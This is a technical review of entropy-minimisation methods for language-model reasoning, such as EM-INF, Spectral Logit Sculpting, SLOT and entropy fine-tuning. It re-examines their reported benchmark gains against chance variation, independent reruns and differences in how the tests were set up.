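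The factor depends on the entropy H and on the gap D between the top two logits. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, their formula simplifies to

$$s = 1 + 0.5\,\sigma(2H + D - 2)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. So s always lies between 1 and 1.5. It comes to 1.34 in the four-token example and only 1.18 for a 51 to 49 split, because a small gap reduces it. SLS therefore acts more gently on a near-tie, where adaptive temperature acts most strongly.

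SLS is likely to lower entropy but not guaranteed to. If the current logits lay entirely along the eight directions, multiplying them by 1.34 would be equivalent to a temperature of 0.75. If they lay entirely outside those directions, multiplying them by 0.85 would be equivalent to a temperature of 1.18, and entropy would rise. Real logits lie partly along the directions and partly outside them, so SLS can also change the order of the tokens, including which one is most likely. Entropy triggers the adjustment and influences its size, but no step brings entropy to a set target.

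The meaning of the eight directions is less clear. Li and colleagues say the directions preserve consistency with the context, but the 512 most likely tokens change at every step, and the method as described doesn't match tokens from one step to the next. If each column holds a rank instead of a particular token, the buffer records how the shape of the ranked scores has varied, but not which tokens the context favours. Adding the same number to every logit should also make no difference, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can alter the split and therefore the output of SLS.

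To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The maths column averages five tests.

| Version | Maths (%) | LeetCode (%) | UGPhysics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLS | 42.7 | 52.2 | 24.2 |
| Without the entropy trigger | 40.2 | 50.6 | 20.7 |
| Without adaptive scaling | 39.5 | 51.1 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary sampling | 40.5 | 47.2 | 23.4 |

Both reduced versions did worse than ordinary sampling in maths and physics, so the spectral step alone doesn't explain the gain there. The drop without the trigger suggests that altering tokens the model already predicts with high confidence hurts performance. Lee and colleagues found that sharpening such tokens helps, but the two results are compatible. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the top-ranked tokens without changing the ranking, while SLS can change it.

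The differences are small in absolute terms. Without the trigger, the model solved 13 fewer of the 372 physics problems and 3 fewer of the 180 LeetCode problems. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. The maths average gives the 83 AMC problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, so one AMC problem changes the average by 0.24 points.

### Other targets and other places to adjust

Several methods also optimise a model's output for each example with its weights frozen, but with a different objective. *∇-Reasoner* follows gradients of likelihood and reward, and *SLOT* (2025) fits a small vector to the prompt. TTSV, the method in *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025), keeps entropy as the objective but places learned vectors in front of the prompt.

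| Method | Adjusts | Objective | Carries over between tokens | Role of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive temperature | One divisor per token | A set entropy | Nothing | Target |
| SLS | The top 512 logits | None, a fixed formula | The last 16 sets of logits | Trigger and part of the formula |
| ∇-Reasoner | The logits of a whole draft | Likelihood and reward | The rest of the draft | Decides which tokens to skip |
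| SLOT | A vector in the last layer | Likelihood of the prompt | The same vector for the whole answer | By-product |
| TTSV | 20 vectors before the prompt | Low entropy | The same vectors for every question | Target |

The loss in *∇-Reasoner* is

$$L(y) = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, r(y \mid x)$$

for a draft answer y to a prompt x, where r is the score from a reward model trained to judge answers and λ sets its weight. The likelihood term keeps the optimiser from finding odd text that happens to score well. It also favours whole answers that the model finds probable, as the power distribution does.

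Tokens are discrete, so a draft can't change gradually from one to another. The program therefore feeds the top token at each position into both models, but calculates the gradient as if it had fed in the softmax probabilities. Unlike in EM-INF, the gradient passes back through the language model, so a mistake late in the draft can lead the program to change a token near the start.

If resampling changes the first token, the model writes a new draft from that token, and the program keeps the change only if the new draft gets a higher reward. The unused part of the higher-reward draft, with its logits, becomes the starting point for the next token. The program skips tokens with low entropy or small gradients. After a fixed number of drafts (eight in the main experiments), the model finishes the answer normally.

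Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.4% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 71.2% for greedy decoding. Most of that gain came from having a reward model, because generating eight answers and keeping the one with the highest reward already gave 77.8%. The gradients also improved the drafts, because the program rejected only 29% of the new ones, while about 66% of ordinary samples would fail to improve on the best so far. The reward model has to use the same vocabulary as the language model, which limits the possible pairings.

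*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also optimises for reward, but it adjusts the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes the logits. It penalises changes according to how far they shift the token probabilities. In six of seven combinations of model and task, this method reached the highest average reward of those compared.

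*SLOT* also adjusts the hidden state just before the last layer, but without a reward model. Before the model answers, the program adds a vector to this hidden state and tunes the vector with about three gradient steps to make the words of the prompt more probable, on the assumption that a model that predicts an instruction better will also follow it better. The program then adds the same vector at every token of the answer and discards it before the next question. Since the last layer is linear, the vector shifts each token's logit by its own fixed amount throughout the answer, which can change which token is most probable.

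On grade-school word problems, the shift raised the logits of words such as "think" and "reasoning". It lowered the logits of digits and, most of all, of the end-of-text token, which tends to make answers longer. The loss doesn't include the entropy of the answer, which can therefore rise or fall. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 57.5% to 66.2% on these problems, but it also followed the required answer format more often, so some of the gain may have come from formatting.

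Results on harder tests were uneven. Across twelve models, the change on MATH-500 ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points. A 70-billion-weight model gained ten points on AIME 2024, which is three problems out of 30. When a smaller model used one to five steps at the standard learning rate, its AIME scores were 33.3%, 30.0%, 26.7%, 30.0% and 23.3%, against 26.7% without SLOT. This variation looks more like chance than an effect of the number of steps. The method adds little computation because the program can store the hidden states and rerun only the last layer. Five steps added 8% to the total running time.

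Kang and colleagues argue that a change in the last layer comes too late to guide the model's reasoning. They put their 20 vectors before the prompt so that the vectors affect every layer. They optimise the vectors to lower the average entropy of the model's answers to the test questions, without using the correct answers, and then keep them fixed for the whole test. This requires gradients through the entire model and repeated passes over the questions, so it resembles training except that the weights don't change.

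The gains also resembled those from training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4%, a gain of 23.4 points, compared with the 15.0 points that Kang and colleagues list for fine-tuning all the weights to minimise entropy. Better formatting could account for part of the rise, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same procedure lowered the MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 49.4%, though the average over four maths tests rose by 0.4 points.

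## What gains were reported, and do they hold up?

EM-INF and adaptive temperature produced much smaller gains than the 23 points Kang and colleagues reported for their learned vectors. Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on three instruct models, drawing one answer per problem at temperature 0.1. The table gives the average percentage score on five maths tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
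|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at 0.1 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 19.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 45.1 | 40.8 | 19.6 |
| Iterative refinement, 3 rounds | 44.2 | 40.1 | 19.9 |
| Self-consistency, 4 answers | 45.4 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive temperature | 45.3 | 43.3 | 23.1 |
| EM-INF | 46.4 | 42.0 | 21.7 |

Both methods did better than ordinary sampling on all three models. EM-INF gained 2.2, 1.5 and 2.1 points. Adaptive temperature, the simpler method, gained 1.1, 2.8 and 3.5 points, more than EM-INF on two of the three models.

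On UGPhysics, EM-INF raised the three models' scores, in the same order as before, from 18.6% to 23.1%, from 23.4% to 26.9% and from 17.5% to 20.4%. Adaptive temperature reached 23.7%, 25.8% and 19.9%. On LeetCode, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 47.2% to 51.7% and Llama from 10.6% to 14.4%. The maths model solved one of the 180 LeetCode problems with or without EM-INF.

EM-INF and adaptive temperature were each compared with ordinary sampling on seven tests with three models, giving 21 comparisons per method. EM-INF raised the score in 16 of them and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.3 points. Adaptive temperature raised it in 19, and its average gain was 2.7 points. Agarwal and colleagues describe the gain from the two methods as 3% on average.

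### From percentages to problems

The maths averages give each test the same weight, regardless of its size. To show where the gains came from, the table converts the percentages back into numbers of problems and lists how many more or fewer each model solved with EM-INF than with ordinary sampling. The OlympiadBench figures may be off by one because of rounding.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
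|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | +5 | −1 | +12 |
| AMC | 83 | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| AIME | 90 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Minerva | 272 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | −3 | +5 | +5 |
| All maths | 1,619 | +9 | +10 | +24 |
| LeetCode | 180 | 0 | +8 | +7 |
| UGPhysics | 372 | +17 | +13 | +11 |

With EM-INF, the maths model solved ten more problems on AMC and AIME and one fewer across the other three tests, which together have 1,446 problems. Those ten problems account for the whole 2.2-point rise in its average score. Across all 1,619 problems, the gain is about 0.6 percentage points for each Qwen model and 1.5 for Llama.

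With adaptive temperature, the maths model's average score rose by 1.1 points, although it solved about seven fewer problems in total. It solved about 17 fewer on OlympiadBench, where each problem moves the average by only 0.03 points, and six more on AMC, where each problem moves it by 0.24.

Weighting the tests equally is common and keeps the largest one from dominating. But it also makes the headline figures depend mostly on the two smallest tests, where chance affects the scores most.

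### The SciCode claim

The paper's best-known result is on SciCode. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Agarwal and colleagues write that EM-INF lets Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct match or exceed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The SciCode problems came with background notes written by scientists. The table converts the percentages into the number of problems solved.

| Model and method | Subproblems (of 288) | Main problems (of 65) |
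|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary sampling | 73 | 3 |
| Same, greedy decoding | 73 | 3 |
| Same, iterative refinement | 71 | 5 |
| Same, adaptive temperature | 83 | 5 |
| Same, EM-INF | 78 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 102 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 8 |

Qwen with EM-INF solved one more main problem than GPT-4o and one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the subproblems, it solved 24 fewer than GPT-4o, ten fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro and one more than Claude 3 Opus. The claim in the abstract therefore holds only for the main problems. The comparison models all date from 2024, and newer ones have long superseded them, so even a clear win over GPT-4o would not put Qwen near the current leaders.

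The rise from three main problems solved to seven is also weak evidence that EM-INF helped. In the most favourable case, EM-INF fixed four problems and broke none. If it had no real effect, each of those four problems would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

Each main problem depends on all of its subproblems, so the main-problem score can change a lot depending on which few subproblems are solved. For example, adaptive temperature solved five more subproblems than EM-INF but two fewer main problems.

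Results with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were mixed too. EM-INF raised the number of subproblems the model solved from 33 to 48, the largest gain on SciCode, while adaptive temperature raised it to 38. The model solved one main problem with EM-INF, none with ordinary sampling and two with greedy decoding.

Agarwal and colleagues report that EM-INF beats adaptive temperature by 3% on SciCode. But which method does better depends on the model and the kind of problem, so EM-INF may have no consistent advantage for reordering to explain.

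### One answer against several

Agarwal and colleagues also compared EM-INF on AMC with self-consistency using 4, 8 and 16 answers per problem. They report that EM-INF reached better accuracy in a third of the time. In a separate calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EM-INF matched four-answer self-consistency with a third of the computation.

Most of that saving comes from generating one answer instead of several, and greedy decoding saves just as much. Greedy decoding was also as accurate as self-consistency on AMC, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 36 problems with self-consistency, 37 with greedy decoding and 38 with EM-INF.

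Agarwal and colleagues tested self-consistency, which relies on varied answers, under poor conditions. They used a temperature of 0.1 unless they specified otherwise, and for self-consistency they specified only the number of answers. Four answers sampled at 0.1 will often be nearly identical.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's Minerva score with self-consistency also looks wrong. It fell from 41.2% to 33.5%, a loss of 21 problems. Voting among four similar answers should hardly change the score, so the drop more likely came from a difference in how the program extracted or compared answers. If the score had stayed at 41.2%, self-consistency's maths average would have been 41.9%, almost the same as EM-INF's 42.0%.

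The paper's text says EM-INF beats self-consistency by 4% on AIME. In its results table, EM-INF solved three more problems than self-consistency with the maths model, one more with the general Qwen model and one fewer with Llama.

EM-INF adds less to self-consistency as the number of answers grows, so a developer who can generate many answers has little reason to combine the two.

### How much could chance explain?

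A test is a sample of the problems that its authors could have chosen. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if they had drawn a different sample of the same size. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 5.5 points for the maths model's score of 48.2% on AMC, 3.0 points each for AIME and Minerva, about 2 each for MATH-500, OlympiadBench and UGPhysics, and 2.6 for the main problems in SciCode. The average over the five maths tests has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

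These figures overstate the uncertainty in comparing two methods on the same problems, because an unusually hard selection of problems lowers both scores and changes the difference between them less. The comparison depends on how many problems each method solved that the other missed. On AIME, the maths model went from 8 correct answers to 13. If EM-INF corrected five wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If it corrected ten and spoiled five, the figure is about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues report only totals, so either could be true.

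Scores can change between runs of the same method. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes the sequence of random draws). Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Agarwal and colleagues give a single score for each method and no estimate of its variation.

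Hochlehnert and colleagues also evaluated two of the EM-INF models. They ran each model ten times on AIME and AMC and three times on the other benchmarks. The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 12.3 ± 3.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.0 ± 3.9 | 52.8 ± 4.8 |
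| MATH-500 | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| Minerva | 35.0 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 1.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 38.7 ± 1.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues used larger versions of AIME and AMC, which would reduce the standard deviations to about 2 points on AIME and 3 on AMC if each problem is about as unpredictable in both versions. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. Under these assumptions, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 1.0 point in the maths average for the maths model and 1.2 points for the general one.

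EM-INF's gains of 2.2 and 1.5 points are about 2.1 and 1.3 times the estimated chance variation. The first gain would be fairly unusual by chance alone, but the second would not. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores are more repeatable at lower temperatures, so runs at a temperature of 0.1 probably vary less than this estimate assumes.

Scores also vary for reasons other than the random seed. Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's AIME score at 26.6% but changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Prompt wording and the maximum answer length also affected scores. A comparison is fair only if all of these are the same for both methods.

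Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several published training methods in their standard set-up and found that some reported gains disappeared. For example, the OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several maths tests, but repeated runs showed no statistically significant difference.

EM-INF raised 16 of 21 scores, whereas random variation alone should raise and lower scores about equally often. But Agarwal and colleagues could have biased the results upwards when they chose their settings. They recommend the thresholds and numbers of gradient steps that worked best, so they must have tried several combinations. They describe a validation set for their training experiments, but they don't describe choosing these settings on problems separate from the test problems.

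Choosing the best of several runs by their scores on the test itself favours lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would average 3.5 points above the true level. Ordinary sampling has no such advantage, because its temperature is fixed at 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues may have chosen their settings in a way that avoids this problem, but the paper gives no details. The same concern applies to the choice of α in adaptive temperature.

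### What is left to gain at a temperature of 0.1?

Comparing greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.1 shows how much there was to gain from removing the little randomness that remained. Greedy decoding raised the maths average by 0.9 points on the maths model and 0.3 on the general Qwen model, and made no difference on Llama. But in total it solved about six fewer maths problems on the maths model and one fewer on each of the others.

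The contrast is sharper on UGPhysics.

| Problems solved on UGPhysics (of 372) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at 0.1 | 69 | 87 | 65 |
| EM-INF | 86 | 100 | 76 |
| Greedy decoding | 70 | 88 | 60 |

EM-INF should fall between the other two methods in randomness, but it scored well above both. Removing part of the randomness apparently added 17 and 13 problems to the two Qwen models' scores, although removing all of it changed each score by one problem.

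Moderate sharpening can in principle beat both unsharpened sampling and greedy decoding. A correct solution might need the most likely token at one position, where it leads by a wide margin, and a close second choice at another. Moderate sharpening would make the first more likely and still allow the second, which greedy decoding would always miss. But other problems would have the opposite pattern, and nothing in EM-INF's loss favours the cases where sharpening helps. Since the two extremes score almost the same, a difference this large suggests either luck or some other difference between the runs.

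The sampling temperature could be such a difference. If the runs with EM-INF or adaptive temperature used a higher sampling temperature than the baseline, they could have been more random than ordinary sampling, in which case any gain would not have come from lower entropy. Agarwal and colleagues state a default of 0.1 for all methods, so this is only a possibility to check when repeating the experiment.

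A baseline sampled at a higher temperature leaves more room for improvement, so any method that reduces randomness could show a gain over it, as could simply lowering the temperature. *Entropy Regularization* reports greedy results partly because greedy decoding did better than sampling at a temperature of 0.8 in its experiments. Greedy decoding is a more demanding baseline because it needs no extra computation or settings. EM-INF beat it by 1.3, 1.2 and 2.1 points on the maths average.

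Lower randomness doesn't help every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that higher temperatures gave the best scores but also more variation between runs. They advise choosing the best temperature for each model before comparing methods. Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with only two temperatures, 0 and 0.1.

### An independent rerun

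Li and colleagues ran EM-INF themselves as a comparison for Spectral Logit Sculpting, on both Qwen models and the same seven tests. They used the same settings throughout, with the threshold and number of steps within the recommended ranges. Each table cell gives the result without EM-INF, then with it.

| | General model, original | General model, rerun | Maths model, original | Maths model, rerun |
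|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths average (%) | 40.5 → 42.0 | 40.5 → 40.3 | 44.2 → 46.4 | 43.8 → 44.2 |
| AMC (of 83) | 34 → 38 | 39 → 36 | 40 → 45 | 42 → 45 |
| AIME (of 90) | 8 → 10 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 13 | 10 → 8 |
| LeetCode (of 180) | 85 → 93 | 85 → 90 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| UGPhysics (of 372) | 87 → 100 | 87 → 85 | 69 → 86 | 71 → 65 |

The gain in the maths average disappeared on the general model and shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4 on the maths model. On UGPhysics, the gains of 13 and 17 problems became losses of two and six. The LeetCode gain on the general model held up best, falling from eight problems to five, but greedy decoding gained three without any optimisation.

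The total number of problems solved is less discouraging than the average score. On the general model, EM-INF solved about nine more maths problems than ordinary sampling in the rerun, close to the ten in the original. It gained eight on OlympiadBench and five on MATH-500, but its average still fell because the loss of three on AMC outweighed those gains. On the maths model, the total rose by only one or two, compared with nine in the original.

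The totals from both papers are consistent with either a real gain of around half a percentage point or no gain. On the general model, the run-to-run variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured implies that two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 14 problems in total.

The two papers also report different scores for the unadjusted models. On AMC, the general model solved 34 problems in Agarwal and colleagues' tests and 39 in Li and colleagues' tests. That difference of five is larger than EM-INF's original gain of four. Greedy decoding raised the first score to 37 and lowered the second to 34. These differences came from methods that should produce almost the same text, so a gain of four or five AMC problems is hard to interpret.

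On Minerva, Agarwal and colleagues report 41.2% and 43.4% for the two unadjusted Qwen models, while Li and colleagues report 36.0% and 35.3%, close to the averages of 34.9% and 35.0% from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The gap of 5 to 8 points is too large and consistent to be noise between runs, so Agarwal and colleagues probably used a different prompt or a more lenient way of matching answers. This needn't bias their comparison between methods if they evaluated every method the same way.

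The two papers' UGPhysics scores without EM-INF are almost the same, so a difference in marking is unlikely to explain their opposite results. The difference arose in the runs with EM-INF and could have come from different settings, a different optimiser, a different order of temperature and optimisation, or chance. Scores on this test also varied considerably without EM-INF. In the rerun, the maths model solved 71 problems with ordinary sampling and 59 with greedy decoding.

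The rerun also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues report only one score per test, as the original did, and don't state their sampling temperature. They were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to look for EM-INF's best settings. Four of their seven unadjusted scores for the general model, including the one for UGPhysics, match the original to the decimal. Nearly deterministic decoding with the same evaluation code could produce these matches, but so could reusing the published figures. If they reused the figures, their comparison on those tests would mix results from two laboratories.

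The same caution applies to the paper's own method, Spectral Logit Sculpting. On the general model, more than half of its gain in the maths average came from AMC, where it solved five more problems than ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling had solved five more AMC problems than greedy decoding.

### Figures that later papers carried over

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its EM-INF results directly from the original publication, as its appendix explains, so it does not independently confirm them. It lists EM-INF at 21.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same score as Agarwal and colleagues on each of the five maths tests. Its scores for ordinary sampling, greedy decoding, self-consistency, refinement and adaptive temperature also match the original to the decimal.

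Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with those of their own method, GUARD. If entropy at the start of a reasoning step is unusually high for that answer, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Two of the three begin with an added phrase such as "Wait," to make the model reconsider. GUARD averaged 26.7% on Llama, five points above EM-INF.

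That lead may be partly due to differences in the test set-up. Zhu and colleagues describe an AMC test of 40 problems, whereas the EM-INF score comes from 83. Zhu and colleagues also allowed answers of up to 10,000 tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the length limit can change scores considerably. A fair comparison would run EM-INF and GUARD on the same problems with the same length limit.

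*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that lowering entropy token by token improves reasoning, but Legrand and colleagues did not run EM-INF either. They argue that uncertainty at single tokens is noisy and can mislead, and they apply the idea to whole reasoning steps instead. The model writes two, four or eight candidates for each step, and the program keeps the one where the model's predictions are furthest from uniform on average.

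On MATH-500, this method did better than greedy decoding across Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It also matched or beat self-consistency in most cases while generating a similar number of tokens. That is several times as many tokens as a single answer takes, an increase that EM-INF avoids.

Legrand and colleagues ran their greedy baseline eight times and plotted all eight scores, so a reader can see whether the new method's result falls outside the baseline's usual spread. The EM-INF results lack such a check. The check is most needed for Llama, where both entropy methods raised the score on all seven tests and EM-INF solved 24 more maths problems. Li and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and Zhu and colleagues copied the Llama figures, so neither paper independently measured the Llama gains, which were the most consistent in the original paper.

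## How do the gains compare with those of entropy-minimising fine-tuning?

EM-INF and adaptive temperature raised the maths averages by one to four points, and part of that may be chance. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a model to minimise entropy on problems without answers, and its average on the same five tests rose by 15 to 18 points. But the gains were measured on different models, and training can change an answer in ways that adjusting the logits cannot.

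### What the training methods optimise

EM-FT and EM-RL both begin with answers that the model writes itself. For an answer y, the program adds up the entropy of the model's prediction at every token:

$$S(y) = \sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here π is the model with its current weights, and $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and all the text before token t. EM-FT uses S(y) as its loss and holds the answer's text fixed while it changes the weights. It sharpens predictions along both right and wrong answers.

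EM-RL has two forms. The token-level form uses −S(y) as the reward, and the sequence-level form uses the log-probability of the answer:

$$\log \pi(y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model samples one of two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The token-level reward for that step is −0.67 whichever token it samples, because the entropy is the same. The sequence-level reward is −0.51 for the more likely token and −0.92 for the other.

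The program samples four answers to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other three, a technique called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). An answer becomes more probable only if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in the other three. A small penalty also limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

Both rewards are sums over tokens, so they penalise length. At an average of 0.3 nats per token, a 500-token answer receives a reward of −150 and a 1,000-token answer receives −300. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) separated the effects of uncertainty and length and found that the implicit length penalty also contributes to the gains. EM-INF has no such penalty, because its loss covers one token at a time.

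### The two parts of the entropy gradient

The entropy of a model's whole answer is the average of S(y) over all the answers it might write. Changing the weights affects this average in two ways: it alters the entropies along each answer, and it alters how often the model writes each answer. Huang and colleagues applied the product rule to get the exact gradient:

$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[S(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

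𝔼 is an average over sampled answers. EM-FT keeps only the first term, which sharpens each token of a given text, and token-level EM-RL keeps only the second, which favours low-entropy answers. Sequence-level EM-RL follows the full gradient. If the derivation starts from −log π(y) instead of S(y), the first term averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

Adjusting the logits reproduces only the first term of the gradient, and only at the current token. Suppose the model chooses A as its first token with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it is evenly split between two continuations, and after B it is certain of one. Suppose also that the logits at each position can change independently. The first term would then raise A's logit by about 0.10 per unit step, because A is the likelier token. The second term would lower it by about 0.17, because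 choosing A leads to more uncertainty later. The full gradient therefore moves probability towards B, while EM-INF moves it towards A, and neither calculation depends on which answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues tested the two terms on Whisper, a speech recognition model, adapting it to each recording and then resetting it. With several sampled transcriptions, the second term worked better than the first, and using both (the full gradient) usually worked best. With only one sample, the second term became unstable. On accented English, the full gradient cut the share of wrong words from 19.35% to 17.05%, while the first term alone, applied to a single greedy transcription, cut it to 18.77%. A recording largely determines its correct transcription, so the same ranking may not hold for long mathematical solutions.

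### Scores from a base model

For their maths experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of school and competition problems. For comparison, they also ran RLOO with labels, rewarding answers that matched the known solution. The table gives percentage scores.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
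|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 24.9 |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 51.8 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 40.2 |
| EM-RL, sequence-level | 67.2 | 53.0 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| EM-RL, token-level | 70.8 | 57.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.9 |
| RLOO with labels | 73.0 | 57.8 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 43.9 |

Token-level EM-RL solved about 745 of the 1,619 problems, roughly 320 more than the untrained model and about five fewer than labelled RLOO. Two runs of the same method typically differ by around 14 problems, so luck cannot explain the gain over the untrained model. EM-FT solved about 290 more problems than the untrained model, although it did slightly worse on AIME. It needed about a thirteenth of the computation, because it sampled one answer per prompt and stopped after 40 training steps instead of 100.

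A separate set of EM-FT runs with the penalty for drifting from the original model averaged 39.6% with one sampled answer per prompt and 41.7% with four. Most of that difference came from AIME and Minerva, and the other three scores hardly changed.

Agarwal and colleagues trained without correct answers, but they used correct answers to decide when to stop, by measuring accuracy on a validation set. The stopping point matters because entropy training can harm the model if it continues for too long. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards that use only the model's own outputs. With all five, accuracy rose and then fell. Different settings changed when the decline began, but almost none prevented it.

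With both entropy rewards, the model ended up repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. He et al. averaged the entropy over tokens, so padding an answer with predictable text improved its reward. EM-RL uses summed rewards, which padding does not improve, so training with them might fail differently. A developer with no labelled problems would still have to guess when to stop training. EM-INF avoids this problem because its changes do not accumulate.

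### Different starting points

The 18-point gain from training and the 2-point gain from EM-INF are not directly comparable because the two methods started from different models. The training runs started from a base model that averaged 24.9%, a low score that is itself disputed, while the EM-INF runs started from instruct models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% before any adjustment, more than the base model reached with any of the training methods, including labelled RLOO. Ordinary instruct training had already brought at least as large an improvement, so any gain from EM-INF had to come on top of that.

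The coding experiments started from a more advanced model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already trained on worked solutions. Direct entropy minimisation (EM-FT) lost nearly all of its advantage here, raising the model's average on two coding tests only from 22.3% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning on token-level entropy (token-level EM-RL) raised it to 27.0%, close to the 27.5% reached by RLOO with labelled data. Much of the EM-RL gain came from LiveCodeBench, a set of 511 recent programming problems, where the score rose from 18.4% to 24.5%, or by about 31 problems.

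In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruct models. They used both kinds of entropy reward and a third called self-certainty, which measures how far predictions are from uniform. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, while instruct models improved little or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues then blended the weights of a base model and its instruct version and trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruct model improved, a 20% blend barely improved, and the pure instruct model did not. They attribute these differences to the entropy of the starting model, which was 0.81 for the base model and 0.38 for the instruct model. However, the 15% and 20% blends had very different results despite similar entropies (0.49 and 0.44). Blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so entropy may not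 be the cause.

Their breakdown for the base model Qwen2.5-3B supports that alternative. On MATH-500, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps. The number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. The model had become better at presenting answers, but no better at finding them. After 40 steps, the total had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235, but their own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

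### The same model on the same tests

Agarwal and colleagues used both training and inference methods on the same maths tests with only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report the trained models' scores for each test, and the table gives the averages.

| Method | Changes weights | Uses labels as reward | Average (%) | Gain (points) | Problems solved (of 1,619) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | No | No | 19.6 | – | 386 |
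| EM-RL, token-level | Yes | No | 19.9 | 0.3 | 382 |
| EM-FT | Yes | No | 20.5 | 0.9 | 394 |
| EM-RL, sequence-level | Yes | No | 20.5 | 0.9 | 392 |
| EM-INF | No | No | 21.7 | 2.1 | 410 |
| Adaptive temperature | No | No | 23.1 | 3.5 | 422 |
| RLOO with labels | Yes | Yes | 25.6 | 6.0 | 497 |

Here the order is reversed. Both inference methods beat all three forms of entropy training, and the simplest one, lowering the temperature, did best.

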